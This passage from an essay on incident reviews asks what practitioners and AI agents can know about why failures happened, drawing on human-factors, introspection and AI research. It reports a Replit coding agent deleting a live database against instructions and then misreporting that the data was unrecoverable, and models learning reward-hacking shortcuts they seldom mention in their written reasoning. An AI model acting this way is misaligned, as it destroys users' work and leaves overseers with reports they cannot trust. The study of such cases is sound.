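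Investigators who stop looking for a single cause can use a practitioner's account to find out what she knew, wanted and expected when she acted. Dekker gives the example of two pilots who "ignored" a warning light on a private jet, which later pitched so violently that seven passengers died. The light had been on for months. The pilots could have prevented the violent movements by slowing down, but this was not in any manual or checklist. Saying that they "ignored" the light judges them without explaining what they did.

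Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, in *Behind Human Error*, call an explanation that ends with somebody's error a "first story". A "second story" treats the error as an effect of weaknesses in the organisation and explains why the action made sense at the time. Hochstein (2024), in *What if everybody did everything right?*, suggests that reviewers can reach a second story by assuming that everybody made the best decision their information, constraints and incentives allowed, and then asking how the incident could still have happened.

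Assuming that everybody acted well helps reviewers generate questions, but it is a poor way to reach a verdict because reviewers who assume it cannot discover that somebody acted badly. In the Cruise case, it might have helped explain why the taxi's software pulled over, but it would have been a bad guide to why the company left the dragging out of its report.

### Chains of "why" and questions about "how"

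Many companies teach staff to find a root cause with the Five Whys. A reviewer asks why the incident happened, then asks why about each answer, for about five rounds. Allspaw wants software companies to abandon the method.

A hotel chain uses an AI agent to manage reservations. On a Friday, an engineer instructs it to cancel duplicate bookings, and overnight it cancels 400 valid ones. They all belonged to groups, such as wedding parties, whose rooms had shared one customer number since a database change that week. A Five Whys review might go like this:

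1. Why did the guests lose their rooms? The agent mistook their bookings for duplicates.
2. Why? The engineer's instruction did not exclude groups.
3. Why not? She did not know that their rooms now shared a number.
4. Why not? She had not read the notice about the database change.
5. Why not? She did not take notices seriously enough.

Another reviewer asks her how she prepared the change. She says she checked a preview of ten cancellations, and all ten were real duplicates. The preview showed only the newest bookings, and groups book months ahead. Her team receives about 40 notices a week, few of which concern the team. The agent had always asked a person before it cancelled a doubtful booking, so she expected it to ask again. A colleague then tells the reviewer that the supplier had updated the model on Wednesday. The night operator says he saw a cancellation alert, but it had gone off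 every night that week for harmless reasons.

| | Five "why" questions | Questions about "how" |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's part | She missed a notice | She made a check that had always worked |
| Other conditions | The database change | The database change, the preview, the volume of notices, the model update and the false alarms |
| Likely recommendation | Engineers must sign for every notice | Preview a random sample, repair the alert and announce model updates |
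| Still unknown | Whether she would have seen that the notice mattered | Whether the update made the agent stop asking |

Allspaw objects that each "why" has to start from the previous answer, so the reviewer follows one path and misses the others. In this case, the first review never reached the alert. The answers also rely on hindsight, because the instruction looked wrong only after the cancellations. Asking why something happened also tends to turn into asking who was to blame. In a common teaching example, a chain that begins with a failed server ends with a manager who does not train new engineers properly. Staff who expect a review to end in blame may say less.

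These are good objections to a single chain that stops at a person, but the choice between "why" and "how" matters less than Allspaw suggests. "Why did you trust the preview?" would have produced the same useful answer, while "How could you miss the notice?" would probably have produced an apology. A reviewer could also ask several "why" questions about each answer and follow them all.

*Beyond the 'Fix-It' Treadmill* reports a survey on software incident reviews in which 91% of respondents considered collecting a list of repairs the core purpose of their reviews. Its author also observed 12 engineers for three months at a company whose reviews concentrated on how staff had understood the system and where their understandings differed. After one outage, the company found that its security team did not know which versions of the team's networking library other teams were using, and the security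 team began to track them. Developers there used the term "root cause" about four times as often as operations engineers, who seldom used it. Observing one company cannot show whether its reviews prevent more outages than ordinary ones do.

### The effect of the investigator's model

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined several accident investigation manuals in 2009. All the manuals were based on the assumption that accidents follow complex but linear sequences of causes, and most sorted the causes under people, technology, organisation and information. The researchers concluded that "what you look for is what you find", because the causes in a report reflect the investigator's assumptions about how accidents happen. To show that an investigator with different instructions would have found different causes, somebody has to compare several analyses of one accident, because a study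 of manuals alone is not enough.

*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compares four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. Two used AcciMap, which maps factors at every level from the crew to the government. The other two used STAMP, which identifies failures of control and feedback. The STAMP analyses shared 65% of their causal factors and the AcciMap analyses 38%. Between the two methods, the overlap was as low as 8%. The choice of method therefore seems to have affected the findings a great deal, though with only four analyses, some of the difference may come from the analysts.

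Analysts disagree even when they start from the same list of factors. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 safety practitioners analysed the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The researchers gave them the contributing factors, so they only had to place each one in a model of the system and then classify it or link it to others. The practitioners repeated the work a month later. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship, typical agreement between analysts was 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the method. Agreement between an analyst's first and second attempts was 0.47 to 0.49. For two of the three methods, including AcciMap, this was clearly higher than agreement between analysts, but for the version of STAMP tested it was no higher.

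The links analysts drew between factors were the least reliable part of their analyses. Each link is a causal claim, such as that a weak safety policy contributed to a driver's inattention. When analysts used AcciMap a second time, on average only 36% of the links they drew had appeared in their own first version. Most of the analysts were new to the methods and had an hour for each analysis, so an experienced team with more time might do better.

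In another experiment, O'Connor, Walliser and Philips (2010, *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*) asked 22 trained military officers to classify an interview with somebody involved in a dangerous aviation incident. The officers used the US military's version of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a standard list of human and organisational causes. Overall agreement was 0.75, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. But at least half the officers agreed on only 22.5% of the codes that any of them selected as causes.

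The two figures differ so much because most codes plainly do not apply to a given incident, and everybody rejects them. The military version has 147 detailed codes, so two officers who each chose ten, with none in common, would still agree about the other 127, or 86% of the list. An earlier experiment avoids this problem by counting only the chosen codes. In O'Connor (2008), *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, 123 naval aviators each classified one of two real accidents. Two experts had identified 21 causes for one accident and 26 for the other, but only seven codes for the first and ten for the second were chosen by at least half of the aviators who classified it.

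Researchers dispute what such results imply. In *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, replied in a letter that three of the studies they counted as reliable, all from O'Connor's group, owed their high overall agreement to codes that raters had rejected. Shappell, who devised HFACS with Wiegmann, answered that the military had added the detailed codes and that the original 19 categories work better.

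Ergai, Cohen and colleagues support Shappell on this point in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2016). They had 125 safety professionals sort 95 causes into the 19 categories and found the results reliable overall. However, someone else had already picked those causes out of accident reports. Both sides may be right, because people can agree fairly well on how to label a cause and still disagree about what the causes were.

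Agreement between investigators can also come from a shared model. *One event, three investigations* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2017) compares three investigations of the death of a heart patient in a Swedish hospital in 2010. The hospital's investigation took four months, the healthcare regulator's 24 and the national accident authority's 33. The hospital and the accident authority each listed four causes, and the two lists were much the same. The regulator's review followed the hospital's account. All the causes fell within about the last six hours of the patient's life, after a move between two intensive care units.

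None of the three asked why the patient needed different monitoring equipment after moving between units of the same hospital, or whether frequent alarms had led staff to stop responding. Staff told the accident authority that they had noticed no alarms, but the manufacturer's files showed that somebody had silenced four. Wrigstad and colleagues would ask what made silencing an alarm normal, whereas investigators who treat accidents as departures from good practice would see a lapse.

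The three investigations were not independent, since the hospital's report was a main source for the other two. Wrigstad and colleagues also used a model of their own that focuses on the wider healthcare system, and they found that the investigators had neglected it. Their questions are good, but the study does not show that answering them would have explained the death.

### Choosing what to fix

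An organisation can rarely address every factor that contributed to an incident. The hotel chain has to decide whether to change the preview, repair the alert or make the agent ask for approval after 20 cancellations in a night. If no factor is more of a cause than the others, the chain may seem to have no reason to address any one of them first.

Defenders of the safety-science view can reply that it needs no root cause to choose, because it can rank possible changes by their effects:

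net benefit = (P(I) − P(I | fix)) × harm − cost,

where P(I) is the yearly probability of a similar incident and P(I | fix) is that probability after the change. Suppose that the probability is 10% and the harm would be $200,000. A better preview would reduce the probability to 4% and cost $1,000 a year, for a net benefit of $11,000. The approval rule would reduce it to 1% but cost $10,000 in staff time, for a net benefit of $8,000. The company should start with the preview, whether or not anybody calls it the root cause. The approval rule also deserves consideration although nobody did anything wrong by working without one.

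This way of choosing takes account of Cook's argument that blocking the last action before an accident does little good, because the same combination of faults is unlikely to recur and each new safeguard makes the system more complicated. Making engineers sign for notices would probably fail for this reason. Dekker describes airline captains who grew so tired of new procedures, many written after small incidents, that they stopped updating their manuals.

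Critics can answer that the ranking is itself a set of causal claims. The 4% figure is a prediction of what would happen if the company changed the preview, and the engineer's account cannot establish it. If the true figure is 8%, the preview's net benefit falls to $3,000 and the approval rule becomes the better choice. The company needs evidence from tests or past incidents to know which figure is right, just as it would to establish a root cause. In *What you find is not always what you fix*, a study of how investigators arrive at recommendations, Lundberg et al. (2010) found that other considerations also affect the choice in practice.

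AI systems are also harder to review because they may change before anybody finishes the review. In the abstract of the QCon San Francisco talk *It's Never the Thing That Broke* (2026), Vanessa Huerta Granda points out that models, prompts and agents' permissions may all be different by the time a company acts on what it has learned. If the hotel chain's supplier updates the model again, the estimates for both fixes may be out of date.

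The critics' answer also applies to the list of contributing factors. In *The Complexity of Failure*, Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr (2011) question whether an investigation can produce the "true story" of an accident, and Dekker writes that investigators construct causes rather than find them. This is persuasive about which factor is called the root cause, but much less persuasive about which factors belong on the list, because calling a factor necessary is also a causal claim and can be false.

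In the training case, the reruns showed that the hard problems did not belong on the list of factors, since the model cheated without them. A review that collected everyone's account and rejected the idea of a root cause might still have included them, because the whole team believed they had contributed. Simply combining more analyses doesn't help either. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* points out that pooling unreliable analyses may add real factors to the list, but it also adds false ones.

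## Whether practitioners can know why a model failed

Hindsight and self-interest distort a witness's account of what they once knew. The engineer in the invented training case never knew what caused the cheating, so even a perfect memory would not have let her explain it. Defenders and critics of interviews disagree about how often practitioners are in her position. The answer depends partly on what people can know about their own decisions and partly on what they can know about a model.

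### The reasons people give for their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked for their reasons, people offer a plausible theory, usually without noticing that it is one. In one of the studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it had affected their choice, virtually all of them said no.

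Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an older experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to hold at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier brushed against a cord so that it swung, and many then solved the problem within a minute. Few of them mentioned the swinging cord when he asked how they had got the idea. Some had also watched him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he knew was useless, and they credited that instead. The engineer made a similar mistake when she credited the one change she knew about.

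The best evidence for Nisbett and Wilson's view came when they described some of their experiments to people who had not taken part, and asked what would influence somebody in that situation. The guesses closely matched the reasons that participants had given. If participants could observe their own thinking, their explanations should have been more accurate than the guesses. Such reports will still be right whenever the real cause is also the obvious one, as it was for the helicopter pilot whose engine surged after he had started it without realising.

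K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can accurately put into words what they are attending to, and can still recover much of it shortly afterwards. People make errors when a researcher asks about something they never attended to, or asks for general reasons, because they then have to infer an answer. On this view, the shoppers' mistakes are weak evidence about the reliability of reports in general, because the shoppers had no reason to attend to position.

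Another objection, which Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller raised in 1978, is that nobody could have seen the effect of position from a single choice. The effect appeared only when the researchers compared many shoppers. The engineer had the same difficulty with her one training run.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan to do. Both sides would therefore largely agree on which of an interviewer's questions people can answer reliably.

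| Questions about what she attended to | Questions that require an inference |
|---|---|
| "What was on your screen when you noticed the faster tests?" | "Would you have opened the output if you had been less busy?" |
| "What did you think had made them faster?" | "Did that explanation stop you from looking further?" |
| "What did you expect the reward to do next?" | "Did the climbing reward make you less careful?" |
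| "What did you do after that?" | "Why did the model start to cheat?" |

The second row shows how easily an interviewer can move from asking what someone thought to asking what caused their actions. The engineer can report that she thought of a hardware upgrade. But if she says this thought kept her from opening the output, she is making a claim about cause, and she might have left the file closed anyway. The critical decision method mostly keeps to questions like those on the left, except for its closing "what if" questions.

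Practitioners can answer even the questions on the left well only if they paid attention at the time and still remember. Skilled people do much of their routine work with little attention. An engineer who glances at forty charts a day, for example, may be unable to say anything about the one relevant to the failure. *When Are Interviews Good Enough?* (2014), a conference abstract, treats this inattention and people's tendency to perform for the interviewer as direct threats to interviews. Its evidence is a second analysis of interviews with civilian and military staff just back from a reconstruction mission, which suggested that the validity of retrospective methods may fall rapidly as work becomes more complex.

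Asking people to explain their thinking can also change it. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies and found that people performed about as well when they thought aloud as when they worked in silence, but people told to explain themselves as they worked performed differently, usually better. An engineer who explains a past decision in an interview may likewise reason about it more carefully than she did at the time, and then report this new reasoning as what she thought then.

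### An explanation that its inventors got wrong

Even a practitioner who could report her every thought would still have to infer what happened inside the model. Machine-learning researchers have made mistakes about this under much better conditions than those of an incident. The best-known example concerns batch normalisation, a training technique that Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google published in 2015.

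A neural network consists of layers, each of which does calculations on the numbers it receives from the layer before. During training, the network processes examples in small batches. Batch normalisation rescales each number x within a layer according to its average and spread in the current batch:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

Here μ is the average of x over the batch, σ² is its variance, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β during training, so it can stretch or shift the result if that helps. With this technique, one image classifier reached its previous accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps.

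Ioffe and Szegedy put their explanation of why batch normalisation works in their paper's title, *Accelerating Deep Network Training by Reducing Internal Covariate Shift*. As a network's early layers learn, their outputs keep changing, so the later layers have to keep adjusting to new inputs. Ioffe and Szegedy called this change internal covariate shift and argued that normalisation speeds up training by keeping the inputs steadier. The idea was easy to understand, and many courses and textbooks repeated it.

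In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues tested whether batch normalisation works by keeping the inputs to each layer stable. They trained networks with batch normalisation but added random noise after each normalised layer, changing the average and spread of the noise at every step. This made the later layers' inputs less stable than in a network without normalisation. If stable inputs explained the technique's success, the noise should have removed most of the benefit. But the noisy networks trained almost as well as ordinary normalised ones, and still better than networks without normalisation.

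The same researchers also measured how much each update to the early layers changed the direction in which the later layers' weights needed to move. This change was as large in normalised networks as in others, and sometimes larger. Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that normalisation makes the training problem smoother. Training adjusts a network in small steps, each in the direction that seems to reduce its errors fastest. On a smoother problem, that direction keeps reducing errors over a longer distance, so the steps can be larger.

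Their explanation has not settled the matter either. Awais, Bin Iqbal and Bae (2020) reported ways to get the smoothness and the larger steps without the improvement in performance, and argued that internal covariate shift matters after all. De and Smith (2020) found that, in very deep networks with shortcuts between layers, normalisation makes the signal travel mostly along the shortcuts early in training, which keeps the network trainable. Brock and colleagues (2021) then trained image classifiers without normalisation that matched the best normalised ones. When the International Conference on Machine Learning gave Ioffe and Szegedy's paper its Test of Time award in 2025, practitioners had used the technique for ten years without an agreed explanation of why it works.

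Ioffe and Szegedy, who introduced batch normalization, had the code, could repeat the training whenever they liked, and had no failure to excuse. Thousands of other researchers used the technique, yet three years passed before anybody published a direct test that contradicted Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation of why it worked. An engineer who has to explain an incident within days, from one training run, is in a much worse position to identify the cause.

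The case also shows that a fix can work for reasons its inventors misunderstand. Suppose the training team had gone back to the old mixture of problems and, on the same day, rebuilt the model's software environment with the test files locked. Locking the files would have stopped the cheating, but the team would have taken the result as proof that the hard problems were to blame.

A practitioner who set a permission wrongly, or who can look up the setting, may well know that it let the model act, but she is much less likely to know why the model did so.

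### Developers who felt faster

Some of the clearest evidence on what software practitioners know about cause and effect in their own work comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools for each one.

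Before the coin flip, developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had reduced their time by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. At that rate, a task that took an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, whereas the developers' estimate after the study implies about 48 minutes.

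The developers themselves reported how long each task took. The researchers compared some of these times with screen recordings and excluded tasks with large discrepancies from their detailed analysis. The developers' reports of task times were therefore usable, even though their estimates of how much time AI had saved were badly wrong. They could also predict which tasks would take longer, as their predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so no developer saw how much time AI saved or lost. The researchers could measure that effect only by comparing many randomly assigned tasks.

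The developers seem to have reported what they already believed about AI tools more than what they had observed, as Nisbett and Wilson would have expected. After weeks of work, their estimate was only four percentage points from their prediction. The belief that AI saves time was common among outsiders too. Economists and machine-learning experts who had only read about the study predicted time savings of 39% and 38%.

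Some of the developers' more specific explanations also fitted the data poorly. Several said the experiment had led them to use AI more than they normally would, which might have explained the slowdown. But they slowed down about as much as developers who reported normal use. Others thought they had lost a lot of time waiting for the AI, but in the recordings this took up 4% of their working time. These comparisons involve few people, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying heavily on any single comparison.

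The slowdown finding is out of date. In a second experiment that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for developers who had been in the original study and by 4% for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people working with a newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older one.

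METR also studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Outsiders cannot fully check that causal claim either, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

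AI tools now save time, but people may still misjudge how much. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

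Respondents mostly gave consistent answers to differently worded questions, and METR removed only 3% of respondents for inconsistency. This is evidence that their answers were reliable, but reliable answers can still be wrong. Developers in the 2025 trial gave nearly the same wrong estimate before and after it. METR's staff made the lowest claims. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR's best guess is that this made them more accurate, though it accepts that they may have overcorrected.

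In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used such reports, collected in a staff survey, to help argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because it is so hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

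Estimating time saved and explaining an incident are different tasks, but both require a judgment about what would have happened otherwise. The developers in the trial made that judgment about their own work on familiar projects, with dozens of hours of practice and no embarrassing failure to account for. Practitioners might do better at explaining an incident when the failure leaves obvious traces.

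### AI agents as witnesses

AI agents now do much of the work that practitioners used to describe, and they often write the first account of a failure. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes how Claude, the company's model, responds first when the systems that build and test the company's software break down. Claude wrote the first situation report in every recent incident that had one, and typically posted an analysis within 15 minutes. It also writes a post-mortem.

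Software can save everything an agent read and every command it ran, but the agent's explanations of its own behaviour are less reliable, even though it has no career to protect. A well-known incident in July 2025 showed this. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it then deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

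When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" after seeing empty query results and had ignored his instructions. It also told him he could not restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

The agent correctly reported what it had done but was wrong about whether the data could be recovered. Its statement that it panicked is the hardest to assess, because people often write after a disaster that they panicked, and a model trained on human writing can produce the same sentence whether or not anything like panic occurred inside it. The confession does not deserve the extra weight that readers give to a person's damaging admission, because the agent had no reputation or job to lose. Masad's remedy, separate databases, would protect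 users whatever caused the deletion.

Researchers have compared a model's explanation with its internal process in a simpler case. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One process estimated the rough size of the answer while a parallel one worked out that it must end in 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

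The model learned to add by being trained to get answers right, and it learned to explain addition from people's written explanations. Nothing in that training required its explanation to match the method it used. The researchers' own description is also incomplete because they worked with a simplified copy of the model's internals, though they checked it by changing parts of the original. They said their approach gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

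Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which might be expected to be more accurate than an explanation given afterwards. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to questions. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

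In another part of the study, which closely resembles the invented training case, the researchers trained models in six environments where a shortcut earned the reward without the task being done properly. The models learned to use the shortcut on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the environments they mentioned it in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time. An engineer who searched that reasoning for the cause of the high reward would have found few mentions of the shortcut.

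Other work suggests that models have some access to their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model while it was running and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and almost never reported one when none had been inserted. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices according to randomly assigned priorities, such as how much a flat's size should matter compared with its light. The models could then describe these priorities fairly well, and further training improved their descriptions.

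These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models' self-reports may be more accurate. A detection rate of 20% is still far too low to rely on a single answer, especially about a complicated decision. A company that questions an agent after an incident may also be questioning a new session of the same model, which has only the saved text of the earlier session, just as an outsider reading the log would.

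The use of agents also leaves practitioners with less to report. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) argues that people understand their colleagues' behaviour well enough to predict it, but agents pursue goals in ways no colleague would. Hochstein expects agents to try to repair a serious failure, make it worse, and bring in people only afterwards. Those people would have to work out both the original fault and the effects of the attempted repairs, without having seen either. This is a forecast, though OpenAI's models had already surprised their developers in the Hugging Face breach.

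### Causes in post-mortems that an AI wrote

Alex Palcuie, who works on keeping Claude running at Anthropic, described the strengths and weaknesses of such accounts in a talk at QCon London. On New Year's Eve he asked Claude to look into a rise in server errors. Within seconds it had found the fault in the image-processing code. It then found that about 200 accounts were each sending exactly 22 images and belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period, and it concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported the errors as an ordinary bug.

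Claude did much worse at telling causes from effects. Palcuie's *Can Claude Fix Itself?* illustrates this with a fault he has seen many times. The servers cache intermediate results to avoid repeating calculations. If they lose the cache, they have to process many prompts again, so the number of requests roughly doubles just as errors appear. Claude repeatedly concluded that too many requests had caused the errors and recommended more servers, when the lost cache had caused both the errors and the extra requests.

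Palcuie corrected Claude six or seven times. He could write the answer into its standing instructions, but he expects it to make the same kind of mistake in other situations. He also worries that new colleagues would believe Claude. He acknowledges that people confuse causes and effects in this way too, but an experienced engineer remembers earlier failures that looked the same.

He finds similar faults in Claude's post-mortems. Claude can turn a team's messages and a meeting transcript into a readable document that is about 80% of what he needs. But it settles on one root cause too quickly and lacks the system's history, such as why a team never tested its backup database. His team now tells Claude to insert a "todo" for a human wherever it is unsure, and treats the document as unofficial until someone has resolved every todo. This helps only where Claude recognises that it is unsure, and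 it had shown no uncertainty about the servers.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) provides a larger set of post-mortems that an AI, Claude, helped to write. They cover 22 failures over eight weeks in Wu's personal-assistant system, which is built on language models. The system's automatic checks had reported no problem in any of these cases. Wu's rules required a full diagram of the causal chain before anybody changed the code, largely because Claude would otherwise quickly match symptoms to plausible fixes. In one case, five successive fixes failed to solve a problem that only required copying one file.

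The longest failure lasted 60 days. Backups to an external disk kept failing, and Wu and Claude tested and rejected six explanations, including the disk's format, its ownership settings and a loose connection. The operating system was denying scheduled jobs access. It was also blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned nothing, and the system recorded this as normal. For weeks, neither Wu nor Claude could have known the cause, however carefully they reasoned, because the diagnostic results were misleading. They found the cause in the operating system's log.

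In another failure, an error message got into the notes that a language model was meant to summarise. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the system sent it to Wu as a routine report. An AI that writes a post-mortem from logs, alerts and chat messages could similarly report a stray error as a cause.

Wu's explanations are themselves retrospective accounts. Wu and Claude ran the system and also classified its failures, without independent checks, and Claude co-wrote the post-mortems and helped draft the study. Wu admits these limits and has published the post-mortems and the code. Outsiders can use them to check dates and counts, but would find it harder to check whether each failure had the cause that Wu and Claude gave it. The 60-day case is the most convincing, because Wu and Claude rejected six explanations based on the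 evidence before settling on one.

Flanagan's rule that full and precise details indicate an accurate account is of little use for such documents, because a language model can supply file names, times and error codes for a wrong explanation as easily as for a right one. A wrong explanation can also spread to later investigations. In the system that Anthropic describes, Claude adds the cause of each incident to a file of lessons and reads the file before it investigates the next one. The file can also correct people's mistakes, as in an entry recording that an engineer drew a conclusion from a configuration file before checking the data. But if Claude records a wrong cause, its next investigation will start from that mistake.

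An engineer who reads an AI's explanation 15 minutes into an incident may sincerely give the same explanation, in her own words, in an interview a month later. A researcher who wants to know what the engineer observed for herself should ask what she thought was wrong before she read the AI's explanation.

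## Whether better interviewing removes the distortion

No interviewer could have got the engineer in the invented training case to describe an update she had never heard of. But a good interviewer might have kept hindsight, fading memory and her colleagues' accounts from distorting what she did know. Psychologists have tested most of the usual safeguards and found benefits ranging from none to quite large.

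### Warning people about the bias

The simplest safeguard is to tell practitioners about hindsight bias and ask them to avoid it. Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, tested this on 109 volunteers using 27 two-choice general-knowledge questions. He circled the correct answers and asked people how likely they would have thought each one was if they had not been told it was correct. One group received only this instruction. He also told a second group that their responses were extremely important and asked them to concentrate as hard as they could. A third group read a description of the bias, an example, an explanation of why it happens and a request to do everything possible to avoid it.

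People who had not seen the answers gave the correct ones an average probability of 52.6%. People who had seen them estimated what they would have said without them. Those estimates averaged 62.2% among people given no warning, 61.8% among those who read the appeal for effort, and 63.1% among those who read about the bias. Reading about the bias did not reduce it. Fischhoff let the volunteers choose their sessions and took the 52.6% figure from an earlier experiment, so the size of the bias is less certain than the finding that the warning did not help.

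Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. Only 24% of those who judged the risk in advance thought precautions were necessary, but 57% of those who knew that a flood had followed found the city negligent. Among people who were also told to avoid hindsight bias, the figure was 56%. A reminder about hindsight at the top of a post-mortem template probably has as little effect.

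### Explaining how things could have turned out differently

Fischhoff's warning included sensible advice to consider why the wrong answer might have seemed right, but people could easily ignore it. Researchers have had more success by making people write those reasons down.

Slovic and Fischhoff tested a way to reduce this distortion in 1977 using descriptions of scientific experiments, as Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) recount in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*. People who knew a result found it less surprising, and judged it more likely to recur, than people who considered it only as a possibility. The difference shrank but did not disappear when those who knew the result had to explain how the opposite could have happened.

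Arkes and colleagues (1988) found a similar improvement among 194 neuropsychologists, who read a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some learned which diagnosis was correct and then estimated how probable they would have thought it. Those who first had to give a reason for each diagnosis showed less hindsight bias, though Roese and Vohs note that some remained. This is probably because reasons for a known outcome come to mind more easily than reasons against it, and writing down the latter makes them easier to recall.

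Asking for too many reasons can backfire. Sanna and colleagues (2002) used Fischhoff's story of the war between the British and the Gurkhas. People asked for two thoughts about a different ending considered that ending more likely, but people asked for ten considered it less likely. The second group apparently took their difficulty in finding ten as a sign that the ending was implausible. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend two or three alternatives at most.

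Munnich and colleagues found little hindsight bias in two experiments with 278 people in total. They suspect this was because every participant had to explain an alternative result before making the main judgments. That is possible, but no comparison group skipped this step, so the bias may have been weak from the start.

An interviewer could ask the engineer for two ways the run might have ended well, given what she had seen by 12 March. She might mention new hardware, or a change that made the tests more efficient. This would help her recall why the faster tests had not worried her, and make her less likely to say the cheating had been obvious.

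The interviewer could also ask for two other possible causes of the cheating. The practitioner might suggest a fault in the scoring program or answers that had leaked into the training data, and become less certain that the hard problems caused it. This goes beyond the evidence, because the experiments measured how likely people thought an outcome was, not whether they identified its cause.

### Interviewing early

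On the morning after the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986, Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch had students at Emory University write down how they had heard the news. About two and a half years later, 44 of the students answered the same questions again. The researchers scored each later account from 0 to 7 for its agreement with the original. The average was 2.95. Eleven students scored 0, and only three scored 7.

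The students were still confident, with an average rating of 4.17 out of 5. About a fifth had originally said they first heard the news from television, but nearly half later remembered it that way. When the researchers showed them what they had written in 1986, none of those who had been wrong recovered the original memory. Hearing about a disaster is different from working on a system that fails, and engineers may remember their own work better. But the result is a good reason not to treat a practitioner's confidence about an incident from years ago as a sign of accuracy.

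Delay also leaves more opportunity for hindsight bias. Fischhoff argues that people who still remember their original judgment have no need to reconstruct it, so the bias affects only those who have forgotten. In his experiments, people who learned the correct answers and immediately tried to recall their earlier estimates overstated them by about three percentage points. After about an hour, the error was nearly six points, compared with two for people who had not learned the answers. The two experiments used different questions, so the delay may not explain the whole increase.

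Roese and Vohs suggest that the best time for a retrospective judgment may be within a few hours of the event, once strong emotions have settled, but nobody has established the ideal delay. Interviewing people that soon would be hard in many AI incidents. Even an interview on 20 March, the day somebody found the cheating, would have come eight days after the engineer's decision.

An early interview may not correct people's memory of when they became suspicious. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009) in which people followed a sequence of events and repeatedly estimated how likely a particular outcome was. After learning the outcome, they remembered the pattern of their estimates well but placed the whole pattern too early. The events had taken less than a minute, so the error did not take weeks to develop. An engineer who first felt uneasy on 20 March could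 sincerely say she began to worry on the 18th.

### Interviewing people apart

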